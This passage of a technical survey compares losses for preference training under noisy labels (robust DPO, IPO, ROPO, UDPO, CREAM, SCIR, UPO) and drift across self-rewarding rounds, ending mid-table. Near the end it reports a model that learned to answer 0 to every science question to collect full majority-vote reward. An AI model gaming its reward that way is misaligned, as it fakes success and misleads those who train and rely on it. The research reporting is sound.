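The weight in robust DPO never drops below $\beta\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.033 here. This loss therefore may not have Kruzhilov's stopping margin, the margin at which a pair's weight becomes negligible. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed label pushes the policy in the wrong direction harder than it would under plain DPO, and they rely on correct labels to outweigh it. Each pair in the loop usually has one label, so correct labels outweigh a reversed one only if the policy learns features that many pairs share.

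Overestimating the error rate is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the better answer should always win and the labeller is wrong 30% of the time, the average loss for robust DPO with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 reaches its minimum at a margin of 16.1. If the labeller is wrong only 10% of the time, even the average loss falls without limit as the margin grows. A developer could easily overestimate the error rate by measuring it on random pairs and then training on best-against-worst pairs, which the labeller gets wrong less often.

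### The cost of errors in robust DPO's bound

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also proved how far the learned parameters can be from the best ones. For $n$ pairs and $d$ parameters, the distance is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the slope of the logistic curve over the margins that can occur. Errors enter through the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. More data can make up for them, but the number of pairs has to grow with the square of that factor.

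| Error rate | Estimation error multiplied by | Pairs needed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |
| 45% | 10 | 100 |

The harm also rose steeply at high error rates in Gao and colleagues' experiments with plain DPO.

The bound depends on beta roughly as $e^\beta/\beta$, which is large when beta is very small or very large. When beta is very small, the labels are nearly random even if two policies differ a lot, so they carry little information about which policy is right. When beta is very large, one answer nearly always wins, and the labels no longer show how strong the preference is. The best value depends on how large the log-ratios can get, so the bound does not give a beta to use in practice.

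The proof assumes random errors at a known rate and a starting model whose answers vary in every relevant feature. The simpler bound above also requires a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from the normalising constant. For a neural network, the bound has an additional term that does not vanish with more data.

### IPO's fixed margin

IPO has no setting for the error rate. Its loss is the squared distance from a target margin:

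$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

This loss was designed for pairs in which one answer always wins, where plain DPO keeps widening the margin and the KL penalty loses its effect. The worked pair is exactly at the target, so the loss is zero as labelled and 100 if the label is reversed.

A single wrong label can therefore move the policy's margin only as far as −5. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a pair has many labels, random errors at a rate $e$ shrink the target to $(1-2e)/(2\beta)$, which is 3 at a 20% error rate and 1 at 40%. The policy still learns the correct preference, but with a smaller margin. IPO's gradient is also largest for the pairs furthest from their target, so labels that contradict what the policy has learned get the most weight.

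### Reducing the weight of contradicted labels

ROPO (robust preference optimisation) adds a term that does the opposite. The term is $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, the probability that the policy assigns to the reverse of the label. For the worked pair it is 0.38 as labelled and 0.62 reversed, and the two values add up to 1 for any pair. If $s$ is the value for the correct label, then the average under random errors is

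$$(1-e)\,s + e\,(1-s) = e + (1-2e)\,s$$

Errors shift and shrink the loss curve but leave its minimum in the same place for any error rate below one half, so the method works without knowing the rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) places the term in a wider class of symmetric losses, which were already known to tolerate random errors in classification.

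The term's gradient shrinks when the policy strongly disagrees with a label. Minimising the term also turns slight preferences into absolute ones, because the minimum gives all the probability to whichever answer wins more than half of the time. Liang and colleagues therefore keep the DPO loss at a small weight, partly so that the model does not ignore minority preferences. In their main setting, the term has 14 times the weight of the DPO loss.

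Between passes through the data, the method also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In one test on Reddit summaries, 60% of those pairs had reversed labels, compared with about 34% of the top fifth by DPO loss. The policy then writes three new answers to each dropped prompt, and the method adds a pair that ranks one of the original answers above a new one. In a self-generated dataset, an earlier version of the policy also wrote the original answers, so there is little reason to rank them higher.

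Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, return to an assumed error rate. Their loss, unbiased DPO (UDPO), is

$$-\log\big(1-(1-a)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\big), \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-probability of the given label if a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is reversed. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same expression in 2024 but rejected it because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. That average is still lowest at the right policy if the assumed rate is correct.

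Unlike robust DPO, UDPO tolerates an overestimate of the error rate. If the better answer should always win, UDPO's average loss still favours that answer, and the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. Wang and colleagues suggest an $a$ of 0.8, which assumes that 44% of labels are wrong. At that setting, the loss is within about 12% of 0.2 times ROPO's term, so the two methods are nearly the same. UDPO also shares ROPO's drawback of treating any answer that wins more than 56% of its comparisons as if it should win all of them.

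### Experiments with randomly reversed labels

Robust DPO did best when its assumptions held. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write four continuations of each film review, and used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive continuation in each pair. They then reversed 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps on this partly reversed set, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.82 with IPO. Plain DPO also scored 0.99 when trained on the clean labels.

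They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogues, where the true error rate is unknown. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 after trying values from 0.1 to 0.4 for robust DPO on a smaller model. The improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% with robust DPO, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with smoothing.

Smoothing may do worse than plain DPO because it can correct for the same errors twice. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the policy averages over them, plain DPO already stops at a margin of 13.9 with a beta of 0.1. Smoothing with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 lowers that to 7.5. Smoothing should help more when the policy memorises individual pairs, because plain DPO then keeps increasing the margin without limit.

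ROPO's largest gains were on Reddit summaries. Reversing 40% of the labels cut Llama-2-7B's win rate from 56.8% to 35.2% with plain DPO and from 54.8% to 46.0% with robust DPO. With ROPO, the win rate rose from 78.8% to 79.2%. Smoothing also did poorly, but Liang and colleagues' printed formula for it swaps the two weights. If their code had the same error, the smoothed model was trained to prefer the rejected answers.

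The ROPO paper's results suggest that the loss matters more than filtering, although the paper calls filtering the method's most effective part. With Mistral-7B and 40% of labels reversed, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%. Adding filtering raised it further to 88.1%, and adding the new answers lowered it slightly to 87.7%.

Wang and colleagues compared more losses on newer models. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, averaged over two datasets, each with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels reversed.

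| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, summaries, none reversed | Llama-3.2-3B, summaries, 40% reversed | Llama-3.2-3B, average | Qwen3-1.7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.2% | 56.1% | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| Smoothing | 69.6% | 57.0% | 70.7% | 63.6% |
| IPO | 86.5% | 69.3% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Robust DPO | 85.9% | 77.3% | 84.7% | 74.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 86.8% | 82.9% | 85.3% | 76.6% |
| UDPO | 86.3% | 77.2% | 85.9% | 79.4% |

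UDPO had the highest average for both models, but Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels that are implausible under the policy, did better on the most heavily corrupted summaries. On UltraFeedback, a more complex dataset of general requests, UDPO reached 74.3% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 72.7% for IPO and 65.4% for DPO. Three human annotators also preferred UDPO to DPO in a small test, with win rates of 67.6% and 62.6%.

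The results do not isolate the effect of correcting for label errors. With no labels reversed, IPO and robust DPO both beat plain DPO by about 14 points on summaries, even though IPO caps the margin and robust DPO pushes it further. Smoothing did not help with the errors already in the original labels. The researchers also tuned the extra setting in each of smoothing, robust DPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO at every error level, but kept beta fixed for all methods, so plain DPO got no comparable tuning. They did not test ROPO, the loss most similar to their own.

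### Errors that depend on the answers

Choosing $\varepsilon$ requires some labels that the developer trusts. In a self-rewarding loop, the only labels available may come from the judge, and tuning $\varepsilon$ on those favours the value that best reproduces the judge's mistakes. UDPO needs a less precise estimate of the error rate, and ROPO needs none, but they too rely on most labels being right for every kind of comparison.

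Liang and colleagues argue that one error rate is enough because the order of two answers is arbitrary. That is true of errors that depend on position, but not of errors that depend on length, because an answer keeps its length when the order changes. In the earlier example of a judge biased towards length, error-free labels would favour the short answer 70% of the time, but the judge favours it only 29.5% of the time. The next table gives the margin that minimises each average loss, with a beta of 0.1 and an assumed error rate of 20%. The first column is for a better answer that should always win, and the second is for the short answer.

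| Loss | 20% random errors | Judge biased towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 13.9 | −8.7 |
| Smoothing | 7.5 | −5.0 |
| IPO | 3.0 | −2.1 |
| Robust DPO | no limit | −16.7 |
| UDPO | no limit | −16.7 |
| ROPO's added term | no limit | no limit, towards the long answer |

Every loss pushes the model towards the long answer. Robust DPO and UDPO push it nearly twice as far as plain DPO does, because they treat some of the labels for the short answer as errors. Smoothing and IPO limit how far it moves.

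Wang and colleagues tested errors that vary between pairs by reversing labels more often when a reward model scored the two answers similarly. At an average error rate of 40%, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 68.0% with UDPO, 63.7% with robust DPO and 56.4% with plain DPO. These errors did not favour long answers or any other feature that the policy could learn.

A harder test comes from the label refinement experiments described in the previous section, where a small model's classifier labelled the pairs. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, also tried three other losses in place of plain DPO:

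| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Smoothing | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Accuracy fell between the first and last rounds with every preference loss. Smoothing held up best and robust DPO ended lowest, the reverse of their order in the experiments with random errors. The gap between robust DPO and plain DPO is too small to mean much, but smoothing finished 1.4 points above robust DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that the losses failed because the classifier's errors were systematic and the starting model had also learned from flawed solutions.

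Selecting pairs made more difference than changing the loss. The researchers had kept only the 15% of comparisons in which the classifier was most confident. When they used every comparison, accuracy after one round of plain DPO was 32% instead of 36%.

Training on a separate reward model's scores may handle bias better. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training the policy to match such scores, with an optional extra KL penalty. The method did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The benefit depends on the reward model not sharing the bias, so a model that judges its own answers would need an external scorer.

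Newer methods replace the single error rate with an estimate for each pair. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* learns a weight for every pair using a second training objective. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is right, reversed or a tie, and accordingly reinforces the label, reverses it or neutralises the pair. The tie category suits prompts whose candidates are all equally good. But PLC-DPO bases its estimates on the policy's own margin, so if the policy already prefers long answers, the method may reverse correct labels that favour short ones.

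## Regularisation set by how far the model's judgements agree

A self-rewarding loop that has no trusted labels for estimating the error rate could use disagreement between judgements instead. If two judgements rank the same candidates differently, either one is wrong or the candidates are about equally good, and in both cases the label deserves less trust. A second judgement is often easy to get, because the loop already has the previous round's model and can score answers both with a judge prompt and by implicit reward.

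### What agreement can reveal

Suppose two judges each label 70% of pairs correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. Where they agree, the label is right 84% of the time.

If the judges tend to fail on the same pairs, agreement becomes more common and less informative. The table shows this for different correlations between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same pairs.

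| Correlation of errors | Pairs on which the judges agree | Labels that are right where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 72% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

Agreement can be misleading when the judges share a bias. Suppose both judges favour long answers, and each is right only 40% of the time when the shorter answer is better. Even if their errors on those pairs are otherwise independent, the labels they agree on are right only 31% of the time, so keeping only agreed labels would make this part of the data less accurate.

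### CREAM: comparing a model with its predecessor

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, set the strength of label smoothing by how well two successive models agree. For each prompt, the policy writes five candidates and ranks them by implicit reward. The model from one round earlier ranks the same candidates, and both rankings use the initial model as the reference. Kendall's tau then compares the two rankings over every pair of candidates:

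$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Five candidates make ten pairs. Suppose the current model ranks them in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the previous model in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. The rankings differ on three pairs (1 and 2, 1 and 4, and 3 and 4) and agree on the other seven, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

CREAM averages tau over all prompts and converts the average into a consistency rate:

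$$C = \frac{\bar\tau + 1}{2}$$

C is the share of candidate pairs on which the two models agree. If the models agreed as often on every prompt as they do in the example, C would be 0.7. C is 0.5 on average when the two rankings are unrelated, and 0 when they are opposite.

The training pair consists of the current model's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked candidates. With $\mathcal{L}_+$ for the DPO loss on that pair and $\mathcal{L}_-$ for the loss on the same pair reversed, CREAM minimises

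$$C\,\mathcal{L}_+ + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_-$$

This is label smoothing with an assumed error rate of $1-C$. With $C = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 8.5, so training stops widening the margin between the two answers at that point.

Wang and colleagues derive this loss by adding a term to DPO, with weight $\lambda$, that pulls the preference probability towards one half. They show that the sum is equivalent to the loss above with $C = (1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is zero, $C$ is 1, which gives plain DPO. The paper's text misprints this value as 0, which would reverse every label.

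### Results on Llama-3 and Llama-2

The experiments used small versions of Llama-3 and Llama-2. Both models first had supervised training on about 3,400 examples from Open Assistant, then two rounds of training on their own preference pairs with a beta of 0.1. Most of the 21,000 prompts came from the training sets of five tests: two levels of ARC (school science), OpenBookQA (also school science), SIQA (everyday social situations) and GSM8K (school maths). The table gives the average accuracy on those five tests.

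| Method | Llama-3, round 1 | Llama-3, round 2 | Llama-2, round 1 | Llama-2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| With an added KL-style penalty | 81.03% | 81.81% | 48.40% | 48.08% |
| CREAM with C set by hand | 80.89% | 81.29% | 48.22% | 49.95% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 48.83% | 50.51% |
| Labels from an external reward model | 83.09% | 82.12% | 58.86% | 59.35% |

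Before the first round, Llama-3 scored 80.24% and Llama-2 scored 49.35%. CREAM prevented a collapse on Llama-2 but raised its starting score by only about one point, compared with ten points for external labels. On the larger Llama-2-13B, the score fell from 55.41% to 49.33% over two rounds of plain self-rewarding but rose to 57.46% with CREAM.

The KL-style penalty is the squared difference between the two answers' policy-to-reference probability ratios. It discourages the policy from moving these ratios apart, regardless of how reliable the label is. It prevented most of the damage on Llama-2, which suggests that any kind of regularisation was useful there.

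Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. In another comparison on Llama-3, Wang and colleagues multiplied the plain DPO loss by 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and got 81.29%, 80.62% and 80.99% after one round. They trained with AdamW, which largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, so the runs should have been almost the same. They still differ by up to 0.7 points, about as much as CREAM's lead over plain self-rewarding in the first round. Its 2.7-point lead in the second round is harder to attribute to chance.

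### When the reversed pair gets more weight

If C is below 0.5, the loss gives more weight to the reversed pair than to the original. A rate computed from Kendall's tau can fall below 0.5, but the regulariser that Wang and colleagues started from cannot reverse the weighting, because $(1+\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$ approaches 0.5 from above as $\lambda$ grows.

Wang and colleagues report an average C of 0.39 for CREAM's own training on Llama-3, from the first model to the second. If the loss used that value, it gave the reversed pair a weight of 0.61 and was lowest at a margin of −4.5, so the policy was learning to prefer the answer it had ranked last. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points in that round.

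The rankings in the first round probably contained little information about quality. The implicit reward reflected only the supervised training, because the model had not yet seen any preferences. The previous model was the reference, so its log-ratios were all zero, and CREAM ranked the candidates by log-probability instead. Longer answers usually have lower log-probabilities, so this ranking may have depended mostly on length.

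The reversed push also started at only about a fifth of the strength of plain DPO and stopped at a margin of −4.5. When Wang and colleagues instead multiplied the DPO loss by −0.25, the push against the chosen answer had no stopping point, and the model could no longer write fluent sentences. Setting a minimum of 0.5 for C would avoid training on reversed preferences.

### One number for the whole round

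CREAM's argument concerns individual labels, but its loss uses the same C for every pair in a round. Wang and colleagues also tried giving each prompt its own C. On Llama-3, this variant scored 81.16% and 82.24% in the two rounds, below the 81.72% and 83.37% scored with the averaged C.

If agreement identified the wrong labels, using a separate C for each prompt should have worked better. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to noise, since each prompt's C depends on only ten comparisons. Separate values might still be useful with a more precise measure. The experiment supports using CREAM to choose the amount of smoothing automatically, but not to find mislabelled pairs.

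Computing C automatically seems to help somewhat. When Wang and colleagues instead set C by hand, trying values between 0.1 and 0.9, the results after two rounds were 2.1 points lower on Llama-3 and 0.6 points lower on Llama-2. Computing C also lets it change between rounds and avoids a search.

### SCIR: two scores from the same model

When one model scores responses in two different ways, the errors may be less similar than when two versions of the model use the same score. SCIR (self-consistent internal rewards), which Zhou and colleagues used on Mistral-7B, relies on this. It trains only on pairs where the judge prompt and the implicit reward agree, and adds a loss that makes them agree more often.

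SCIR rechecks each pair during training instead of fixing its label at the start of the round. It averages the judge's preference over four prompts, which combine two wordings with both orders of the answers. This removes some errors that depend on wording or position before SCIR compares the judge's preference with the implicit reward.

The added loss applies when one of the scores gives an answer a probability above 0.7. Let $p$ be the probability that the implicit reward gives the first answer, and $q$ the judge's probability for it. When $p$ is the confident score, the loss treats it as fixed and adds the KL divergence of the judge's prediction from it to the entropy of the judge's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The two parts add up to

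$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 0.75, this expression is lowest when $q$ is 1, so the loss pushes the judge past 75% towards certainty. Zhou and colleagues wanted confident predictions, because two scores that both gave 50% to every pair would agree perfectly and be useless. But if the implicit reward is wrong, the loss trains the judge to make the same mistake. Likewise, when the judge is the confident score and is wrong, the loss trains the implicit reward to make the judge's mistake.

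On RewardBench, the labels on which both scores agreed were more accurate than the labels from either score alone, even without the added consistency loss. This supports using agreement as a filter. But in ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of the agreed labels fell from round to round. With the added loss it rose, so in this case training for consistency also made the labels more accurate.

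Over three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, while ordinary self-rewarding ended at 24.0%. Zhou and colleagues then removed one component at a time from the last round of training on the base Mistral-7B, whose win rate was 18.5% at the start of that round.

| Version of the last round | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Full SCIR | 24.9% |
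| Without the consistency loss | 22.7% |
| Without selecting agreed pairs | 22.4% |
| Without the length penalty | 23.4% |
| With fewer judge prompts | 23.8% |

No single component accounts for most of the 6.4-point gain in that round. SCIR hardly changed accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge.

### Uncertainty estimated with dropout

A single model can also give several judgements if dropout is used to vary its output. *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this variation to filter pairs. Its method, UPO, first trains three models on a labelled preference dataset: the policy, a reward model and an estimator. The estimator reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the probability that the first is better.

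In each round, the reward model ranks the policy's answers, and UPO pairs answers from the top half with answers from the bottom half. The estimator then judges each pair ten times with dropout on. UPO measures uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the ten predictions, and is more likely to select pairs with low uncertainty.

If all ten predictions are 0.6, the two entropies are equal and the uncertainty is zero. If five predictions are 0.9 and five are 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the uncertainty is 0.21. The measure therefore detects differences between the ten runs, not close calls. Ten predictions of exactly 0.5 also give an uncertainty of zero, so UPO treats a pair as reliable when the estimator consistently scores the two answers as equal, and a forced choice between them can pass the filter.

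UPO also softens the label of each selected pair. The printed formula sets the weight of the reversed label to $1/(P+1)$, where $P$ is the pair's probability of selection. Since $P$ is at most 1, this weight is never below 0.5. With thousands of pairs, $P$ is small and the weight is close to 1, so the policy would learn almost entirely from reversed labels. The reported improvements make it unlikely that the experiments used the formula as printed.

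On AlpacaEval 2, a Zephyr-7B model had a length-controlled win rate of 9.1% after ordinary DPO and 13.0% after UPO. UPO without the uncertainty estimator reached 10.8%, so selecting pairs by uncertainty accounts for more than half of the gain. Removing the softened labels lowered the win rate only slightly, to 12.7%. In mathematics, a version of UPO for individual reasoning steps raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 88.5% to 88.9% on GSM8K and from 55.8% to 56.3% on MATH.

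Wang and colleagues tested the filter directly by comparing selection rules on three sets of 200 pairs with known labels. The error rate with UPO was more than 20 percentage points lower than with random selection, but only about three points lower, or about six pairs in 200, than with selection by the largest reward gap. The reward scores already available in the loop were therefore enough to achieve most of the reduction in errors.

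UPO's estimator was also trained on labelled preferences, which provide information that a self-rewarding loop lacks. The ten runs share the same training data and nearly all the same parameters, so if that training introduced a bias towards long answers, all ten are likely to have it.

### Weighting by a small model's confidence

The most recent of these methods does without a second judgement. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small language model as a reward model on 30% of a human preference dataset. The small model labelled the remaining 70%, and a larger model trained on those labels. If the small model scores the chosen answer $g$ higher than the rejected one, the pair's loss is multiplied by

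$$2\,\big(\sigma(g) - 0.5\big)$$

A score gap of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, a gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Unlike CREAM, this method never trains on the reversed pair. A doubtful pair has less influence on the policy, but the margin that minimises its loss does not change.

Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model preferred the trained model's answer to that of the supervised model it started from. The results below are averages over three datasets for Qwen2.5-14B, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the labeller.

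| Loss | Human labels | Small model's labels, equal weights | Small model's labels, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| IPO | 74.6% | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust DPO | 73.5% | 74.6% | 77.3% |

The weighted labels did best with every loss, but the columns differ in more than weighting. The labeller in the equal-weights column used an implicit reward instead of a trained reward score. On Anthropic's dialogues, implicit-reward labellers matched 52% to 57% of human labels, compared with 63% to 69% for the new labellers. The starting models also differed, because each had been trained on answers that its own labeller preferred. A model trained on human labels was therefore compared with a different model in each column.

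In a cleaner comparison, between two weighting formulas on Qwen2.5-7B, the formula above averaged 72.7%, while $\sigma(g)$ itself, which never gives a weight below 0.5, averaged 69.4%. Reducing the weight of doubtful pairs almost to zero was therefore clearly better than halving it. Weighting was also better than discarding doubtful pairs. Across several datasets and two model families, it averaged 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs. All of these results come from single runs.

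High confidence, like a wide score gap, does not protect against a consistent bias. Afzali and colleagues can correct some biases because they train the small model on human labels, but a loop without human labels cannot correct them this way.

### Do different judges make different mistakes?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much agreement between models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people served as the right answer. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges carry as much information as

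$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges counted as about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the figure above 2.6.

Agreement was still informative, since the judges were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. But they were wrong in 9.1% of the unanimous cases, whereas independent judges would have been wrong in only about 0.02%. On pairwise preferences from RewardBench, the nine judges were again worth about two independent ones. Asking them to reason first made their errors more alike on the sentence task, and choosing judges from different companies helped little.

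These were separate models, while CREAM compares two versions of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how similar the errors of closely related models can be. When two models both got a four-option question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if errors were random. Two Llama models, one of them built on a text model closely related to the other, did so 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

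Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language model judges and models built specifically to make decisions agreed with each other more than with the correct labels.

CREAM's figures fit this pattern. Its consistency rate reached 0.92 in the second comparison, which amounts to assuming that 8% of labels are wrong. But the model ranked at most about 70% of test pairs correctly, on RewardBench and on pairs it had generated itself. Two judges with 70% accuracy agree on 92% of pairs when the correlation between their errors is about 0.8. By the earlier calculation, agreement then raises label accuracy by only two percentage points. This is a rough estimate because the consistency rate and the accuracy come from different sets of pairs.

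Wang and colleagues also tested CREAM with an external reward model as the second judge, in place of the previous model. After one round, Llama-2's average accuracy was 50.2% with the external judge and 48.8% with the previous model. Llama-3's was almost the same with either, at 81.6% and 81.7%. Llama-2, the weaker model, gained more from the external judge, as one would expect if its successive versions repeated the same mistakes. However, the gain was small, and the external judge lowered Llama-2's GSM8K score.

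### When agreement becomes the target

Agreement between successive models also depends on how much the model changes. If a round left the policy unchanged, the two rankings would be identical and C would be 1, however poor the rankings were. Under plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, the first two models agreed on 39% of candidate pairs and the next two on 46%, compared with 73% and 92% under CREAM. Smoothing holds the policy closer to its predecessor, so it would raise these figures even if the labels did not improve. CREAM's labels were more accurate than those of plain self-rewarding, but the gain was much smaller than the rise in agreement.

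Reinforcement learning on majority votes rewards agreement directly, and agreement can then grow faster than accuracy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the policy's most probable answer drives that answer's probability to 1, whether it is right or wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-7B on majority votes for competition problems. The share of votes for the leading answer rose much faster than in training with an answer key, but accuracy did not rise to match.

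The policy can also learn to give the same answer to every problem, which guarantees agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to give 0 as its final answer to science questions. On one chemistry problem, its reasoning reached the correct answer of 68.4 grams, but every sample then ended with 0 and earned full reward. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describes improvement followed by collapse as a known pattern in this kind of training.

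Other experiments have had better results. *ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge without human labels, rewarding it for consistent verdicts and critiques. The judge achieved the best results in the paper's comparison on standard preference benchmarks, so its accuracy improved along with its consistency. This can happen if the judge starts out right more often than wrong on most pairs, because moving towards its usual verdict then corrects more labels than it spoils.

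*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace an answer key, and whether the errors in a batch share a component. Errors with no shared component largely cancel when training averages over many examples, as random label errors do in DPO.

Changing the question is one way to make the judgements less alike. *Co-rewarding* (2025) looks for agreement between the model's answers to a problem and to a reworded version of it. The accuracy of its votes stayed stable during training, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rewording a problem may remove errors caused by its wording, but a model with a false belief about the subject will usually give the same wrong answer to both versions.

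## Drift and shrinking gains over successive rounds

Beta, softened labels and agreement weights all limit how far the policy moves within a round. Most loops then use the new policy as the reference model for the next round, so the distance from the reference resets to zero. Over several rounds, the policy can move much further than the value of beta suggests, but the improvement per round tends to shrink.

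### How the penalties add up

The best policy for a single round multiplies the reference model's probability for every answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the result. Suppose the reward stays the same throughout and each round takes the previous policy as its reference. With $\pi_0$ for the first model and $T$ for the number of rounds,

$$\pi_T \;\propto\; \pi_{T-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{T-2}\,e^{2r/\beta} \;\propto\; \dots \;\propto\; \pi_0\,e^{Tr/\beta}$$

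The last expression is also the best policy for one round with a coefficient of $\beta/T$. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ therefore act like one round at $\beta \approx 0.033$. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by 0.2, each round multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 7.4, and three rounds multiply them by about 400.

The KL divergence grows faster still. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the divergence from the first model grows with the square of the number of rounds, so three rounds with a divergence of 2 each end at 18, not 6. By this calculation, a developer who wants three rounds to move the policy only as far as one round with a beta of 0.1 would need to set beta to 0.3. Real rewards have a maximum, which eventually slows the growth in divergence, and real training usually stops short of the best policy.

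Random label errors limit how far the policy moves within a round, but this limit also resets when the next round starts from a new reference model. With 20% of labels wrong and a beta of 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of 13.9 relative to the current reference model. If the same comparison appears in three successive rounds, the policy can reach a margin of about 42 relative to the first model.

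In a self-rewarding loop, the reward changes with the judge, and the exponent contains the sum of the rewards from all rounds. Suppose each round's scores consist of quality, a constant bias towards long answers and fresh random errors, all equally large. After nine rounds, quality and bias have nine times their original weight, but the random errors have only three times theirs because they partly cancel. Repeated rounds therefore reduce the influence of random errors relative to quality, but not the influence of the length bias.

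### Which model to measure from

Keeping the first model as the reference in every round prevents drift from accumulating. With a fixed reward, the best policy is then the same in every round, and later rounds only help the policy get closer to it. A compromise is to use an average of all earlier models as the reference. The table shows how far each choice lets the policy move from the first model, in multiples of what one round allows. These multiples hold if averaging models amounts to averaging their log-probabilities.

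| Reference model in each round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal average of all earlier models | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Previous model | 2 | 3 | 10 |

A fixed reference model is not always safer. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with constantly refreshed samples, answer length was more likely to collapse if the reference model stayed fixed. Reward on held-out problems fell at the same time as length. They suspect the cause was the spread of lengths, with one group of very short answers and another of very long ones. The DPO loss limits only the margin between two answers, so a fixed reference does not by itself prevent a general shift towards short answers.

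Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested the averaging approach. After each round, they take a weighted average of the parameters of the policies from all rounds so far, and use the merged model as the next reference model. They freeze the policies and train the averaging weights on preference pairs, so that the merged model favours the chosen answers. An added term keeps the weights spread out. Without it, nearly all the weight went to a single model, and the final win rate was 63.0% instead of 68.4%.

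Fu and Xue trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, with a beta of 0.1. They used an external reward model to label the policy's candidate answers, then reversed some of the labels at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Labels reversed | Previous model as reference, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
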